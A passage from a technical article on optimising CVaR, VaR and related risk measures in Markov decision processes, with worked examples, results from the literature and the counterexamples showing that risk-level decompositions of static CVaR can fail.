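If the run has no fixed end and $\gamma$ is below 1, each sweep of the recursion multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in value iteration. The best policy is then the same function of state and remaining distance at every step. The agent doesn't have to track time separately, as it did under the ERM with discounting, because the division by $\gamma$ builds the effect of time into $d$. Bäuerle and Ott assumed bounded costs, and Uğurlu (2015) extended the approach to unbounded ones in *Controlled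 Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs*. Wang and Chapman note that Bäuerle and Glauner generalised it in 2021 to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels.

The agent's caution depends on $d$. If $d is so large that the run will miss the threshold whatever happens, every extra unit of reward reduces the shortfall by one unit, so the agent maximises its mean reward. If $d$ is so low that the run will meet the threshold whatever happens, all actions are equally good. The agent has a reason to give up some mean reward for safety only when $d$ is between these extremes.

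### The two-step gamble

In the two-step gamble, step one gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. In step two, the agent either takes 0 for certain or gambles, winning 4 with probability 0.8 and losing 6 with probability 0.2, for a mean of 2. The goal is to maximise CVaR at $\alpha=60\%$.

When $z=10$, a first reward of 0 leaves a remaining distance of 10. Playing safe then leaves a shortfall of 10, while gambling leaves 6 with probability 0.8 and 16 with probability 0.2, an average of 8, so the agent should gamble. After a first reward of 10, the remaining distance is 0. Playing safe leaves no shortfall and gambling leaves 1.2 on average, so the agent should play safe. The average shortfall at the start is therefore 4, and the formula gives $10-4/0.6=3.33$.

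| Threshold z | After 0 | After 10 | Average shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | either | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 4 | gamble | either | 1 | 2.33 |
| 10 | gamble | safe | 4 | 3.33 |
| 14 | gamble | gamble | 7 | 2.33 |

No other threshold gives more than 3.33. Direct calculation confirms this value: the worst 60% of runs under this plan consist of 10% that end at −6, 40% that end at 4 and 10% that end at 10, for an average of 3.33. The CVaR is 2.33 for always gambling, 1.67 for never gambling and 0.67 for gambling only after earning 10. A policy for step two that ignores the first reward can't do better than 2.33, even if it randomises.

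A local search over $z$ can miss the maximum. In this example the result climbs to 3.33 at $z=10$, drops to 2.33 at $z=11.5$, stays there until $z=14$ and then drops again, so a local search that starts at 13 has no slope to follow. Bäuerle and Ott warn that the curve can have such shapes in general, but they also bound its steepness, so a grid search is enough. Raising $z$ never lowers the average shortfall, so the result can't rise by more than one unit per unit of $z$, and the best point on a grid with spacing $\delta$ gives a result within $\delta$ of the maximum.

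One backward pass covers all thresholds, because $z$ is only the starting value of $d$. The recursion doesn't contain $\alpha$ either, so the same table of actions works for every $\alpha$, and only the starting value of $d$ differs.

### An agent that reconsiders

Suppose the agent drops the plan after step one and applies the 60% CVaR afresh to what remains. The worst 60% of the gamble's outcomes are 20% that lose 6 and 40% that win 4, which average 0.67 and so beat a certain 0. The first reward adds the same amount to both options, so the agent gambles whatever that reward was. Its CVaR, as judged from the start, is then 2.33 instead of 3.33.

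A measure is time-consistent if a plan that is best at the start is still best when the agent reconsiders it later. Static CVaR is not time-consistent. The worst 60% of runs under the best plan include all the runs that earned 0 in step one but only a fifth of those that earned 10. After earning 10, the agent must therefore optimise for the worst 20% of what can still happen, where the gamble always loses 6. An agent that instead re-optimises for the worst 60% at this point averages these losses with wins that the original calculation excluded.

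Many robots replan as they go. If a system does this by solving a new 60% problem at every step, the CVaR that the planner computed at the start doesn't describe what the system will do. Updating $d$ and keeping to the original table avoids this.

Bäuerle and Ott suggest using $z$, rather than $\alpha$, to express how cautious the decision-maker is. Someone who wants the smallest average shortfall below 10 has no reason to change the plan halfway, because solving the problem again at step two with the updated distance gives the same solution. This also answers the objection of Defourny and colleagues that a planner shouldn't consider outcomes that are no longer possible, since the decision depends only on the current state and distance. The drawback is that the same $z$ can correspond to different shares of outcomes, so a threshold of 10 may mean the worst 60% in one system and the worst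 2% in another. Nested risk measures are time-consistent by construction, but they don't measure the CVaR of the whole return.

### How the choice of alpha changes the policy

Bäuerle and Ott tested their method on a casino game. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, each with an 80% chance of winning. Before each round, the gambler bets any whole number of units up to the current capital. Bäuerle and Ott computed the best policies for twelve levels of $\alpha$ and simulated each policy 100,000 times. The table gives the CVaR of the final capital for four of these policies.

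| Policy planned for | CVaR at 87.7% | CVaR at 41.6% | CVaR at 14.7% | CVaR at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 87.7% | 36.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 41.6% | 17.18 | 9.63 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 14.7% | 7.66 | 7.28 | 5.96 | 0 |
| α = 2.5% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The policy for 87.7% bets everything every time, so the gambler finishes with 160 units about a third of the time and with nothing otherwise. The policy for 2.5% never bets. Each policy is the best in its own column, but it can do very badly at a smaller $\alpha$ than it was made for. The policy for 14.7%, for example, leaves the gambler with nothing in the worst 2.5% of runs, even though it looks prudent. A planner who is unsure about $\alpha$ should therefore compute a candidate policy's CVaR at several levels before choosing it.

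### Ties between policies

CVaR depends only on the worst share of returns, so policies with the same CVaR can have very different means. At $\alpha=10\%$ in the two-step gamble, the agent should play safe after 0, because gambling would put 10% of all runs at −6. After 10, either choice gives the same CVaR, because playing safe gives 10, gambling gives 14 or 4, and all of these are above the 0 that fills the worst tenth. The CVaR is 0 whether the agent never gambles or gambles only after 10, but the mean is 5 in the first case and 6 in the second. An agent that threw away 9 units after winning 10 would also have an optimal CVaR.

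In the recursion, the tie appears as a shortfall of zero for every action, so a program that takes the first action on its list may return a needlessly poor policy. Bäuerle and Ott give an example at $\alpha=50\%$ in which one of the optimal policies incurs an avoidable cost of 0.5 in half of all runs.

Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, proposed choosing the policy with the highest mean among those with the highest CVaR. Their method first computes a policy that optimises CVaR and estimates its VaR by simulation. To find a second policy, it adds the reward earned so far to the state and computes the best return that the agent can guarantee after each action. The second policy maximises the mean using only actions for which the reward so far plus this guaranteed return is at least the VaR. The agent follows the first policy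 until, by this calculation, the run no longer counts towards the tail, and then switches to the second.

The two-stage method was compared with the CVaR policy alone and with the risk-neutral policy, using 20,000 runs each. In an inventory problem with ten purchasing decisions, the results at $\alpha=2\%$ were as follows:

| Policy | Average profit in the worst 2% of runs | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
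| Risk-neutral | −16.4 | 164.4 |
| CVaR only | 13.5 | 113.8 |
| CVaR, then mean | 13.1 | 149.6 |

The small difference in the tail is within the sampling error, so the second stage recovered about 70% of the mean profit lost to caution. The gain was much smaller in a route-planning problem based on Los Angeles traffic data, where the average journey fell from 167 to 164 minutes. The risk-neutral policy averaged 120 minutes, but its worst 2% of journeys averaged 316 minutes, compared with about 211 under the cautious policies. In a betting game, the best policy for the worst 2% of outcomes was never to bet, so the second stage had nothing to improve. Adding the second stage to CVaR optimisation increased the run time from 5.5 to 13.5 hours on the inventory problem, and by 5% to 30% on the other three problems.

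The first stage uses a recursion that Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015, which tracks a risk level instead of the reward. Hau and colleagues later showed that this recursion can return a suboptimal policy no matter how finely the planner divides the risk levels, so the first stage may not achieve the highest possible CVaR. The proof that a safe continuation exists whenever the agent switches also relies on this recursion.

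The tie-breaking rule works whichever policy the agent followed before, because switching to a policy that can't finish with a total return below the VaR makes the tail no worse. The rule requires the correct VaR, since an estimate that is too low would allow actions that harm the tail.

A planner who tracks the remaining distance can break ties without using risk levels. Among the actions with the smallest average shortfall, the recursion picks the one with the highest mean. If several thresholds give the same best CVaR, the planner compares the means of their policies. A computer program must treat shortfalls as equal when they differ only by rounding error, since otherwise a difference in the twelfth decimal place can decide the action.

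### The cost of one more number

The main complaint about reward tracking is that it takes too much computation. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain that researchers consider it inefficient because the extra variable is continuous and has no natural bounds. Many therefore turned to risk levels, which always lie between 0 and 1. Hau and colleagues point out that their counterexamples don't affect methods that track the reward. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, a 2026 paper on static risk measures, still uses the accumulated cost as its extra state.

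The amount of extra computation needed to track the reward earned so far depends on the rewards. Value iteration for 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps computes 6,000 terms. If every reward is a whole number between −10 and 10, the return has at most 401 possible values, and the recursion computes at most about 2.4 million terms, which is still easy. Values of $d$ outside the range of rewards still obtainable need no table, because there the agent either maximises its mean return or can take any action. If the rewards have two decimal places, the number of terms rises to about 240 million. With arbitrary real rewards, the number of different sums can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

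The planner can keep the table small by rounding each reward down to a multiple of $\varepsilon$. In an undiscounted problem with $T$ steps, this lowers every return, and therefore every CVaR, by less than $T\varepsilon$. The resulting policy's true CVaR is at least the computed value and within $T\varepsilon$ of the best possible. With 20 steps and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the loss is below 1. Discounting complicates this because dividing by $\gamma$ moves $d$ off the grid, so the planner has to interpolate between grid points. Rigter and colleagues used 100 points for the accumulated cost.

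### Exact answers for shortest paths

In a shortest-path problem, the run ends when the system reaches a goal, with no fixed limit on how long this takes, so the remaining distance has no obvious bound. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) gives exact algorithms for this case. In the simplest version, each step has a reward of −1, so the return is minus the number of steps, and a CVaR of −11 means that runs in the worst share take 11 steps on average.

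Suppose that a share $1-\alpha$ of runs has reached the goal by step $n$. All the runs that are still going belong to the worst share, so from then on only their mean matters, and an ordinary shortest-path calculation gives the best policy. The average length of the worst runs is

$$n+\frac{E_n}{\alpha},$$

where $E_n$ is the average number of steps beyond $n$, counted as zero for runs that have finished. This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with $z=-n$. The planner tries $n=0,1,2,\dots$ and can stop as soon as $n$ exceeds the best result so far, because $E_n$ is never negative.

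Meggendorfer gives two ways to do the calculation for each $n$. The first is a linear program for the first $n$ steps, whose variables are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step. The second is a form of value iteration. For each state, it represents all achievable pairs of the probability of finishing within $n$ steps and the average number of steps beyond $n$. These pairs form a convex polygon, so storing its corners is enough.

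The threshold formula allows a simpler recursion that stores one number per state. It starts from the shortest average time to the goal and works backwards for $n$ steps to find the smallest possible $E_n$. The recursion doesn't need to handle the probability of finishing within $n$ steps separately, because the search over $n$ accounts for it.

Meggendorfer tested a prototype at $\alpha=10\%$ on an ordinary desktop processor with 10 GB of memory. In the grid models, a robot must reach its charging station and stand still whenever a wandering janitor is close. The other two models are communication protocols for FireWire cables and wireless networks.

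| Model | States | Lowest average steps | Average steps in worst 10% | Linear program | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, width 4 | 1,270 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 2 s | under 1 s |
| Grid, width 8 | 3,196 | 13.1 | 17.6 | 199 s | 2 s |
| Grid, width 16 | 6,396 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 2,373 s | 11 s |
| Grid, width 32 | 12,796 | 35.9 | 40.8 | over 1 hour | 221 s |
| FireWire | 138,130 | 166.2 | 167.0 | out of memory | 3 s |
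| Wireless network | 87,345 | 48.0 | 62.3 | out of memory | 1 s |

The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard a model is to solve. The FireWire model has more than ten times as many states as the largest grid, but value iteration solved it about 70 times faster. The FireWire model's worst runs are hardly longer than its average ones, so it is a weak test of risk-averse planning. Meggendorfer left the practical differences between the cautious and risk-neutral policies for later work.

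In the worst case, both algorithms take exponential time, and the policy may need a counter that reaches exponentially large values. Meggendorfer shows this with a model in which runs arrive in batches at a decision point, where the agent chooses between a path of medium length and a coin flip between a very short path and a long one. The coin flip is slightly faster on average. The choice doesn't matter for the early batches, because they finish well before the tail begins. For the late batches only the mean matters, so the coin flip is better. The medium path is best for a single batch in between, which straddles the edge of the tail. That batch can arrive so late that the agent has to count an exponential number of steps to recognise it.

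### Maximising the chance of reaching a target

The same extra number works for VaR. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, replace the shortfall at the end of the run with a 1 if the return is at or below a target and a 0 if it is above. The recursion then finds the policy most likely to beat the target. To find the right target, they start with any policy, use its VaR as the target, and look for the policy with the lowest probability of ending at or below it. If that probability is below $\alpha$, the new policy has a higher VaR and the process repeats. Otherwise the current policy is optimal.

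In the two-step gamble at $\alpha=30\%$, an agent that never gambles has a VaR of 0. Gambling after earning 0 in step one cuts the probability of ending at 0 or less from 50% to 10%, so the VaR rises to 4. No policy can bring the probability of ending at 4 or less below 50%, because every run that earns 0 in step one ends at 4 or less, so the search stops after one improvement.

Xia and Pan prove that the process reaches an optimal policy and that the policy doesn't have to randomise. They also study the long-run VaR of the reward in a single step, where the planner needs no extra number because the long-run share of steps with a reward at or below the target is an ordinary average. They report that their method is more efficient than an earlier value iteration for VaR, and apply it to renewable energy in a small power grid.

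Planning with VaR ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. Meggendorfer describes a choice at $\alpha=15\%$ between a reliable route and a shortcut that fails 10% of the time and then leads to a long detour. A planner who maximises VaR takes the shortcut however long the detour is, whereas one who maximises CVaR takes the reliable route if the detour is twice as long. Rounding is also riskier with VaR, because a small change in $d$ can move a large group of runs across a target, while it changes the average shortfall by at most the same amount.

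### Stock augmentation

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend the idea to a wider range of objectives. They call the extra number the stock. The designer chooses its starting value, and each step changes it from $c$ to $(c+r)/\gamma$. If the stock starts at $-z$, it always equals minus the remaining distance.

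Their planner stores the whole distribution of future returns for each combination of state and stock, rather than a single number. At each step it picks the action that gives the best distribution of the stock plus the future return. Marthe and colleagues had proved that storing distributions alone would not widen the range of objectives, but including the stock in the state lets the planner also handle CVaR, other utility functions, and trade-offs between the mean and the violation of constraints. The stock can have several components, for example to keep several quantities near their target levels.

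Ávila Pires and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions on the objective when the number of steps is fixed, and mild sufficient conditions for discounted problems with no fixed end. A central condition is that the objective must rank distributions the same way after they are divided by $\gamma^t$, because the stock plus the future return at step $t$ equals the sum of the starting stock and the whole return, divided by $\gamma^t$. The average shortfall below zero meets this condition because it grows in proportion to the returns. An exponential utility doesn't meet it if $\gamma$ is below 1, which is why the best policy for the ERM had to keep track of the time step. CVaR can be optimised using the average shortfall, but the planner still has to search for the best starting stock.

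For problems too large for a table, they trained a neural network that takes the stock as an input and predicts quantiles of the return. They tested it in small grid worlds and in the video game Pong. A single trained agent could finish Pong with different target scores within a range, depending on the starting stock. This shows that a network can learn to use the stock, but reaching a chosen score in Pong is easier than achieving a good average over the worst 1% of runs, where training data are scarce. The guarantees apply to the exact recursion, not to the trained network.

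## Tracking a risk level instead, and why it can fail

Many researchers optimise static CVaR by adding a running risk level to the state instead of the reward earned so far. The same grid of about twenty levels could then be used for a robot or a warehouse. For several years, most of these researchers believed that this method finds the best policy if the grid is fine enough, until Hau and colleagues published counterexamples in 2023.

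### A risk level for each next state

The method starts from the reweighting form of CVaR given earlier, known as its dual form. With an imaginary adversary choosing the factor $\xi$ for each outcome's probability, it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{\xi}\bigl\{E[\xi X] : 0\le \xi\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\; E[\xi]=1\bigr\}.$$

The condition $E[\xi]=1$ keeps the new probabilities summing to 1. The adversary does best by multiplying the probabilities of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes by $1/\alpha$, the maximum allowed, and all other probabilities by 0. The expectation under these new probabilities is the tail average.

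Now suppose that the run first moves to a state $s$ with probability $p_s$ and earns its return from there. The adversary can work in two stages. It multiplies the probability of reaching $s$ by $\xi_s$, and then it reweights the outcomes that follow $s$. The two factors multiply, and their product may not exceed $1/\alpha$, so the factor inside $s$ can be at most $1/(\alpha\xi_s)$. But that is the dual form of CVaR again, at level $\alpha\xi_s$. Hence

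$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{\xi}\sum_s p_s\,\xi_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi_s}(X\mid s),\qquad 0\le\xi_s\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \sum_s p_s\xi_s=1.$$

Pflug and Pichler published this decomposition in 2016. The new level $y_s=\alpha\xi_s$ is the share of the runs through $s$ that belong to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of all runs, so the levels of the next states average to $\alpha$.

In the two-step gamble at $\alpha=60\%$, the tail under the best plan contained all the runs that earned 0 in step one and a fifth of those that earned 10, so the levels are 100% and 20%, which average to 60%. After a reward of 0, the agent gambles, and the CVaR at level 100% is the gamble's mean of 2. After a reward of 10, it plays safe, and the return is 10 at any level. The adversary's factors are 1.67 and 0.33, so the sum is $0.5\times1.67\times2+0.5\times0.33\times10=3.33$, as before.

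### Value iteration over risk levels

In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues, in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned the decomposition into a planning method. The augmented state is a pair $(s,y)$ of a state and a risk level, and the recursion is

$$V(s,y)=\max_a\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}p(s,a,s')\,\xi(s')\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s',y\,\xi(s'))\bigr),$$

where $\xi$ obeys the same two conditions as before, with $y$ in place of $\alpha$. The agent starts at level $\alpha$. After each step it multiplies its level by the adversary's factor for the state it has reached. Bad luck tends to raise the level, since more of those runs belong to the tail. At level 1 the agent simply maximises its mean return, and at level 0 it plans for the worst case. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in ordinary value iteration.

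The level is continuous, so the planner computes $V$ at a finite set of levels and interpolates between them. Chow and colleagues interpolate $yV(s,y)$ rather than $V$ itself. For a fixed policy with finitely many possible returns, $y$ times the CVaR at level $y$ is piecewise linear in $y$, and with linear interpolation the adversary's problem becomes a linear program. They space the levels geometrically, each one $\theta$ times the last, so the grid is densest near 0. Their bound on the distance to the exact solution of the recursion shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer. They took that solution to be the best CVaR that any policy can reach.

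They also claimed that a single table of actions would work for every starting level, so a planner could solve the problem once and let the user choose $\alpha$ later.

### Protection against model errors

Chow and colleagues proved another result, which doesn't depend on the recursion. Let the adversary change the model itself by multiplying the transition probabilities at step $t$ by factors $\delta_t$, with the new probabilities still summing to 1. Limit the product of the factors along every possible run:

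$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The lowest expected return that the adversary can cause under this budget equals the CVaR at level $\alpha$ under the original model. At $\alpha=10\%$ the budget is 10, so the adversary can make one bad transition ten times as likely, or each of two successive bad transitions about 3.2 times as likely, but it can't multiply the probability of every bad transition by ten. Robust MDPs usually allow the worst case at every step, so they lead to more cautious policies. The equality holds in general only if the factors can depend on the whole run so far, because whether a run belongs to the tail depends on all its rewards.

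This gives a planner a second reason to use CVaR, but the protection is limited in two ways. Multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero, so CVaR doesn't protect against events that the modeller left out. Small persistent errors also use up the budget quickly. If the model understates the chance of some transition by a factor of 1.2, a run that takes such a transition 20 times has a product of about 38, well over a budget of 10.

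Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. A vehicle receives a penalty of 1 for each move and 40 for hitting an obstacle, which also ends the run. 5% of its moves take it to a random neighbouring cell. With 3,312 states and 21 risk levels, the computation took about two hours. They then tested the policies on maps where each obstacle had an even chance of being one cell away from its position on the planner's map. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 of 400 runs, whereas the policy for $\alpha=11\%$ failed in 5.

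On successful runs, the average cost was 18.1 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.9 for the cautious one. These must be discounted costs, since the destination is 48 rows from the start. At $\gamma=0.95$, the difference is roughly ten extra moves, which seems worthwhile for so many fewer collisions. But the experiment compares the cautious policy only with the risk-neutral one, so we can't tell from it whether some other policy has a better CVaR.

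### A value that no policy reaches

The counterexample of Hau and colleagues involves one decision. The system starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky action that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The goal is to maximise CVaR at $\alpha=50\%$.

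If the agent chooses the safe action, the worst half of runs are those through state 1, which all earn 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it chooses the risky one, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that lose 50 and another 30% that earn 10, so the CVaR is $(0.2\times(-50)+0.3\times10)/0.5=-14$. Randomising between the actions doesn't help, so the best possible CVaR is 0.

The recursion gives 4. The levels of the two states must average 50%, so they sum to 100%. In this example, the adversary's new probability for each state equals that state's level. The table shows the reweighted average return for several choices by the adversary.

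| Level in state 1 | Level in state 2 | Risky action | Safe action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 60% | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 40% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 20% | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 100% | 0% | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Each action's true CVaR is the lowest entry in its column, −14 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one. A planner should find the minimum of each column and pick the action with the higher minimum, which gives 0. The recursion instead takes the higher entry in each row and then the minimum of those entries, which is 4.

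In symbols, let $\theta_\pi(y)$ be the reweighted average under policy $\pi$ and levels $y$. Then

$$\max_\pi\min_y\theta_\pi(y)\;\le\;\min_y\max_\pi\theta_\pi(y).$$

The left side is the best CVaR. The agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then picks the levels that hurt the agent most. On the right side, the adversary sets the levels first, and the agent then picks the best action for those levels. The two sides are equal if the problem has a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither player wants to change. Chow and colleagues assumed one, but this example doesn't have it. Against the safe action, the adversary would like to raise the level of state 1 to 100%. In the recursion it stops at 60%, because above that the agent would switch to the risky action. The real agent can't switch in response to the level. It has one action in state 1, and the tail consists of whichever runs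 turn out worst under that action.

A finer grid can't correct an error in the order of the two choices. In this example, interpolating between risk levels of 0% and 100% gives a value of 10. Adding a level of 50% lowers it to 5, and a grid in steps of 10% gives exactly 4, which is the exact solution to the problem with the choices in the wrong order. Finer grids leave the value at 4.

In 2022, Ding and Feinberg removed the grid in *CVaR Optimization for MDPs*. Their algorithm stores the slopes and corners of $yV(s,y)$ exactly, so it has no interpolation error, but it solves the same equations and would also compute 4. They describe the problem as a game and point out that the decision-maker doesn't observe the level the adversary sets. This nearly identifies the flaw, which is that their equations still let the best action depend on that level.

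### When the policy is wrong as well

At a level of 60% the two actions tie, so a program could get the value wrong and still choose the safe action by luck. Another example from Hau and colleagues removes this possibility. State 2 now pays 200, and state 1 offers three actions:

- the safe action pays 0;
- the middle action loses 100 or wins 400 with equal probability;
- the bold action loses 600 with probability 0.25 and wins 600 with probability 0.75.

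At $\alpha=50\%$ the recursion gives state 1 a level of 50% and computes a value of 100. At that level the safe and bold actions tie, and each has a true CVaR of 0. The middle action has a CVaR of 50, but the recursion never chooses it. The safe action looks better below a level of 50%, and the bold one does from 50% upwards.

The loss has no upper limit. If the bold action's stakes rise from 600 to 6,000, the recursion still computes 100 and the tie remains, but the bold action's CVaR becomes −1,350. Hau and colleagues also show that changing the numbers can produce the failure at any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.

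### Levels that contradict one another

Godbout and Durand trace the failure to evaluation. The recursion assigns a value to a table that prescribes an action for each state and level. Following the table, with the level starting at $\alpha$ and updated along the way, gives a true CVaR that can differ from this value. They call the recursion's value minus the true CVaR the CVaR evaluation gap and prove that it is never negative, so the recursion can overstate a policy's CVaR but never understate it.

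The gap is zero exactly when some assignment of levels to partial runs meets three conditions:

- The level starts at $\alpha$ and ends, for each complete run, at the share of that run's probability that falls in the true tail.
- The levels of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, average to the current level.
- At each assigned level, the table prescribes the action that the agent really took.

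In the three-action example, suppose the table selects the safe action in state 1 at levels up to 50% and the bold action at higher levels. The recursion assigns level 50%, so the agent plays safe and earns 0. All runs through state 1 then belong to the worst half, so their level at the end is 100%. By the averaging condition, their level in state 1 must also be 100%, but at that level the table selects the bold action. No assignment can therefore meet all three conditions, and the gap is the full 100.

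In a better table, the agent takes the middle action at risk levels of 50% and above and plays safe below 50%. The recursion computes a value of 50 for this table, which equals its true CVaR and is the best possible. Value iteration doesn't select it because another table has a computed value of 100. Maximising an estimate that is never too low tends to select policies whose value is overestimated.

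Godbout and Durand use the same MDP to refute the claim that one table can serve every starting level. These are the true CVaRs of the three actions:

| α | Safe | Middle | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | −100 | −200 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 75% | 66.7 | 100 | 133.3 |

The best action in state 1 is safe when the starting level is 25%, middle when it is 50% and bold when it is 75%. In all three cases half of the runs through state 1 belong to the tail, so the correct level there is 50% each time, and the table can hold only one action for that state and level. The problem is the choice of extra variable. A better algorithm for filling in the table wouldn't help, because the agent can't pick the best action from the state and level alone. Godbout and Durand count the hoped-for universal table as a major advantage over tracking the reward, but tracking the reward already provides a single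 table that works for every $\alpha$.

### What the planner can still use

The decomposition is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy. If the action doesn't depend on the adversary's level, there is no maximum to exchange with the minimum, and Godbout and Durand's third condition imposes no restriction. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why the error went unnoticed for so long.

The recursion's value also remains an upper bound on the best CVaR, because choosing after the adversary can only help the agent. The planner can therefore check a policy by recording the actions and level updates, treating the recorded level as ordinary memory, and measuring the resulting policy's CVaR by simulation. If this CVaR matches the recursion's value, the policy is optimal up to sampling error. Otherwise, no other policy can be better by more than the difference. In the three-action example,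 the simulated CVaR would be 0 and the recursion's value 100. This gap is a clear warning, although the policy is only 50 worse than the best one.

### The entropic version fails earlier

Ni and Lai proposed a similar decomposition for EVaR in 2022. Hau and colleagues show that it fails even for a fixed policy. Suppose a run earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending only on the starting state, and $\alpha=75\%$. The proposed decomposition gives 0.33, which is the CVaR, while the true EVaR is about 0.14.

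The adversary behind EVaR has a budget of $\log(1/\alpha)$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Divergence adds up over stages, so the adversary can spend part of the budget on the probabilities of the states and the rest on the outcomes inside them. If $q_s$ is the new probability of state $s$ and $y_s$ is its new level, the correct limit is

$$\sum_s q_s\Bigl(\log\frac{q_s}{p_s}+\log\frac{1}{y_s}\Bigr)\le\log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

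Ni and Lai fixed each $y_s$ at $\alpha q_s/p_s$, as in the CVaR decomposition. This reserves some of the budget for outcomes inside the states even when, as here, nothing random happens there. The true adversary sets every $y_s$ to 1 and uses the whole budget on the states. The corrected formula evaluates a policy correctly, but optimising with it again exchanges a maximum with a minimum, which can fail as it does for CVaR. A planner who wants the best EVaR can use the search over $\beta$ described earlier, which needs no risk levels.

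### Value at risk survives

For VaR the decomposition is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)=\sup_{y}\Bigl\{\min_s\mathrm{VaR}_{y_s}(X\mid s) : \sum_s p_s y_s\le\alpha\Bigr\},$$

with every $y_s$ between 0 and 1. Here $y_s$ is an allowance, the probability with which runs through $s$ may fall short of the bar. The planner shares out the total allowance $\alpha$ among the states and looks for the highest bar that all of them can meet.

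In the first counterexample at $\alpha=30\%$, the planner gives state 1 an allowance of 40% and state 2 an allowance of 20%, which average to 30%. The risky action loses with probability 0.4, so its VaR at that allowance is 100. State 2 always yields 10. The lower of these values is 10, which is the best VaR any policy can reach. The safe action would give 0.

The planner, rather than an adversary, chooses these risk levels, because the formula takes a supremum over them. The planner also chooses the policy to maximise the result, and the order of two maximisations can be swapped without changing the answer. The formula still contains a minimum over states, but this causes no trouble because the planner can choose the best action in each state separately. Hau and colleagues extend the recursion to any fixed number of steps and prove that it yields an optimal policy without randomising, though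 the agent has to remember its current risk level.

Li, Zhong and Brandeau had published a very similar recursion in 2022, but their equations optimise a different quantile from the one in their stated objective. The two can differ when a quantile is not unique. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, for example, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. Their stated objective uses the lowest value, 0, but their equations optimise the highest, 1, which is the VaR in this convention. Optimising the lowest would require the average allowance to stay strictly below $\alpha$.

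### Methods that inherit the error

Hau and colleagues name several later methods that rely on the CVaR recursion. Stanko and Macek built a faster version of it in 2019, and Chapman and colleagues used the recursion that year to analyse the safety of stochastic systems. Jin and colleagues applied it to an automated vehicle driving among human drivers. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes extended it in 2021 to planners that learn about an uncertain model as they act. Ding and Feinberg's result also depends on the recursion, as does the first stage of the two-stage method for breaking ties by the mean.

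Although these methods have lost their proof of optimality, a vehicle controlled by one of them may still behave far more safely than a risk-neutral one, as in the obstacle experiment. However, the computed CVaR needs an independent check before an engineer relies on it as a safety margin, because it could be 100 when the system's actual value is 0.

Godbout and Durand recommend planning for one chosen $\alpha$ at a time, but they don't offer a repaired algorithm. Their table with the middle action proves that a correct table can exist for a single starting level. They note that different tables can produce the same behaviour from a given start. Since the recursion never understates, the lowest value among such tables is the most accurate, and if one of these tables is known to have no gap, then every table with the lowest value also has none. It remains open whether every policy that uses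 the full history has at least one table without a gap, and whether a planner can identify such a table without first computing the true tail.

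## Applying the risk measure at every step

A planner who optimises static CVaR has to track an extra number because the measure applies to the return of the whole run. In 2010, Ruszczyński proposed a different objective that needs no extra number. He kept the backward recursion of value iteration and replaced its expectation with a risk measure:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\,\rho\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{t+1}(s')\bigr).$$

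Here $\rho$ is a one-step risk measure, applied only to the randomness of the next state $s'$. If $\rho$ is the mean, this is ordinary value iteration. If $\rho$ is the ERM and there is no discounting, it is the exponential-utility recursion. If $\rho$ is CVaR, the planner sorts the possible next states by reward plus value and averages over the worst fraction $\alpha$. The value of each next state was itself computed by applying $\rho$ to the steps after it, so the result is a nested risk measure.

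The lecture notes *DP for dynamic risk measures*, updated in May 2026, write the CVaR version as a joint search over the action and a threshold. In terms of rewards,

$$V_t(s)=\max_{a,\,z}\Bigl(z-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{s'}p(s,a,s')\max\bigl(z-r(s,a,s')-\gamma V_{t+1}(s'),\,0\bigr)\Bigr).$$

This is the same threshold formula for CVaR, except that each state has its own $z$, which the agent can forget after the step. The notes apply the recursion to an inventory with an average demand of 20 units, where a missing unit costs 5 and an unsold one costs 2. More caution raises the stock level that triggers an order, because the worst outcomes are mostly shortages. The effect is minimal when the standard deviation of demand is only about 3.5.

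### When the recursion finds the best policy

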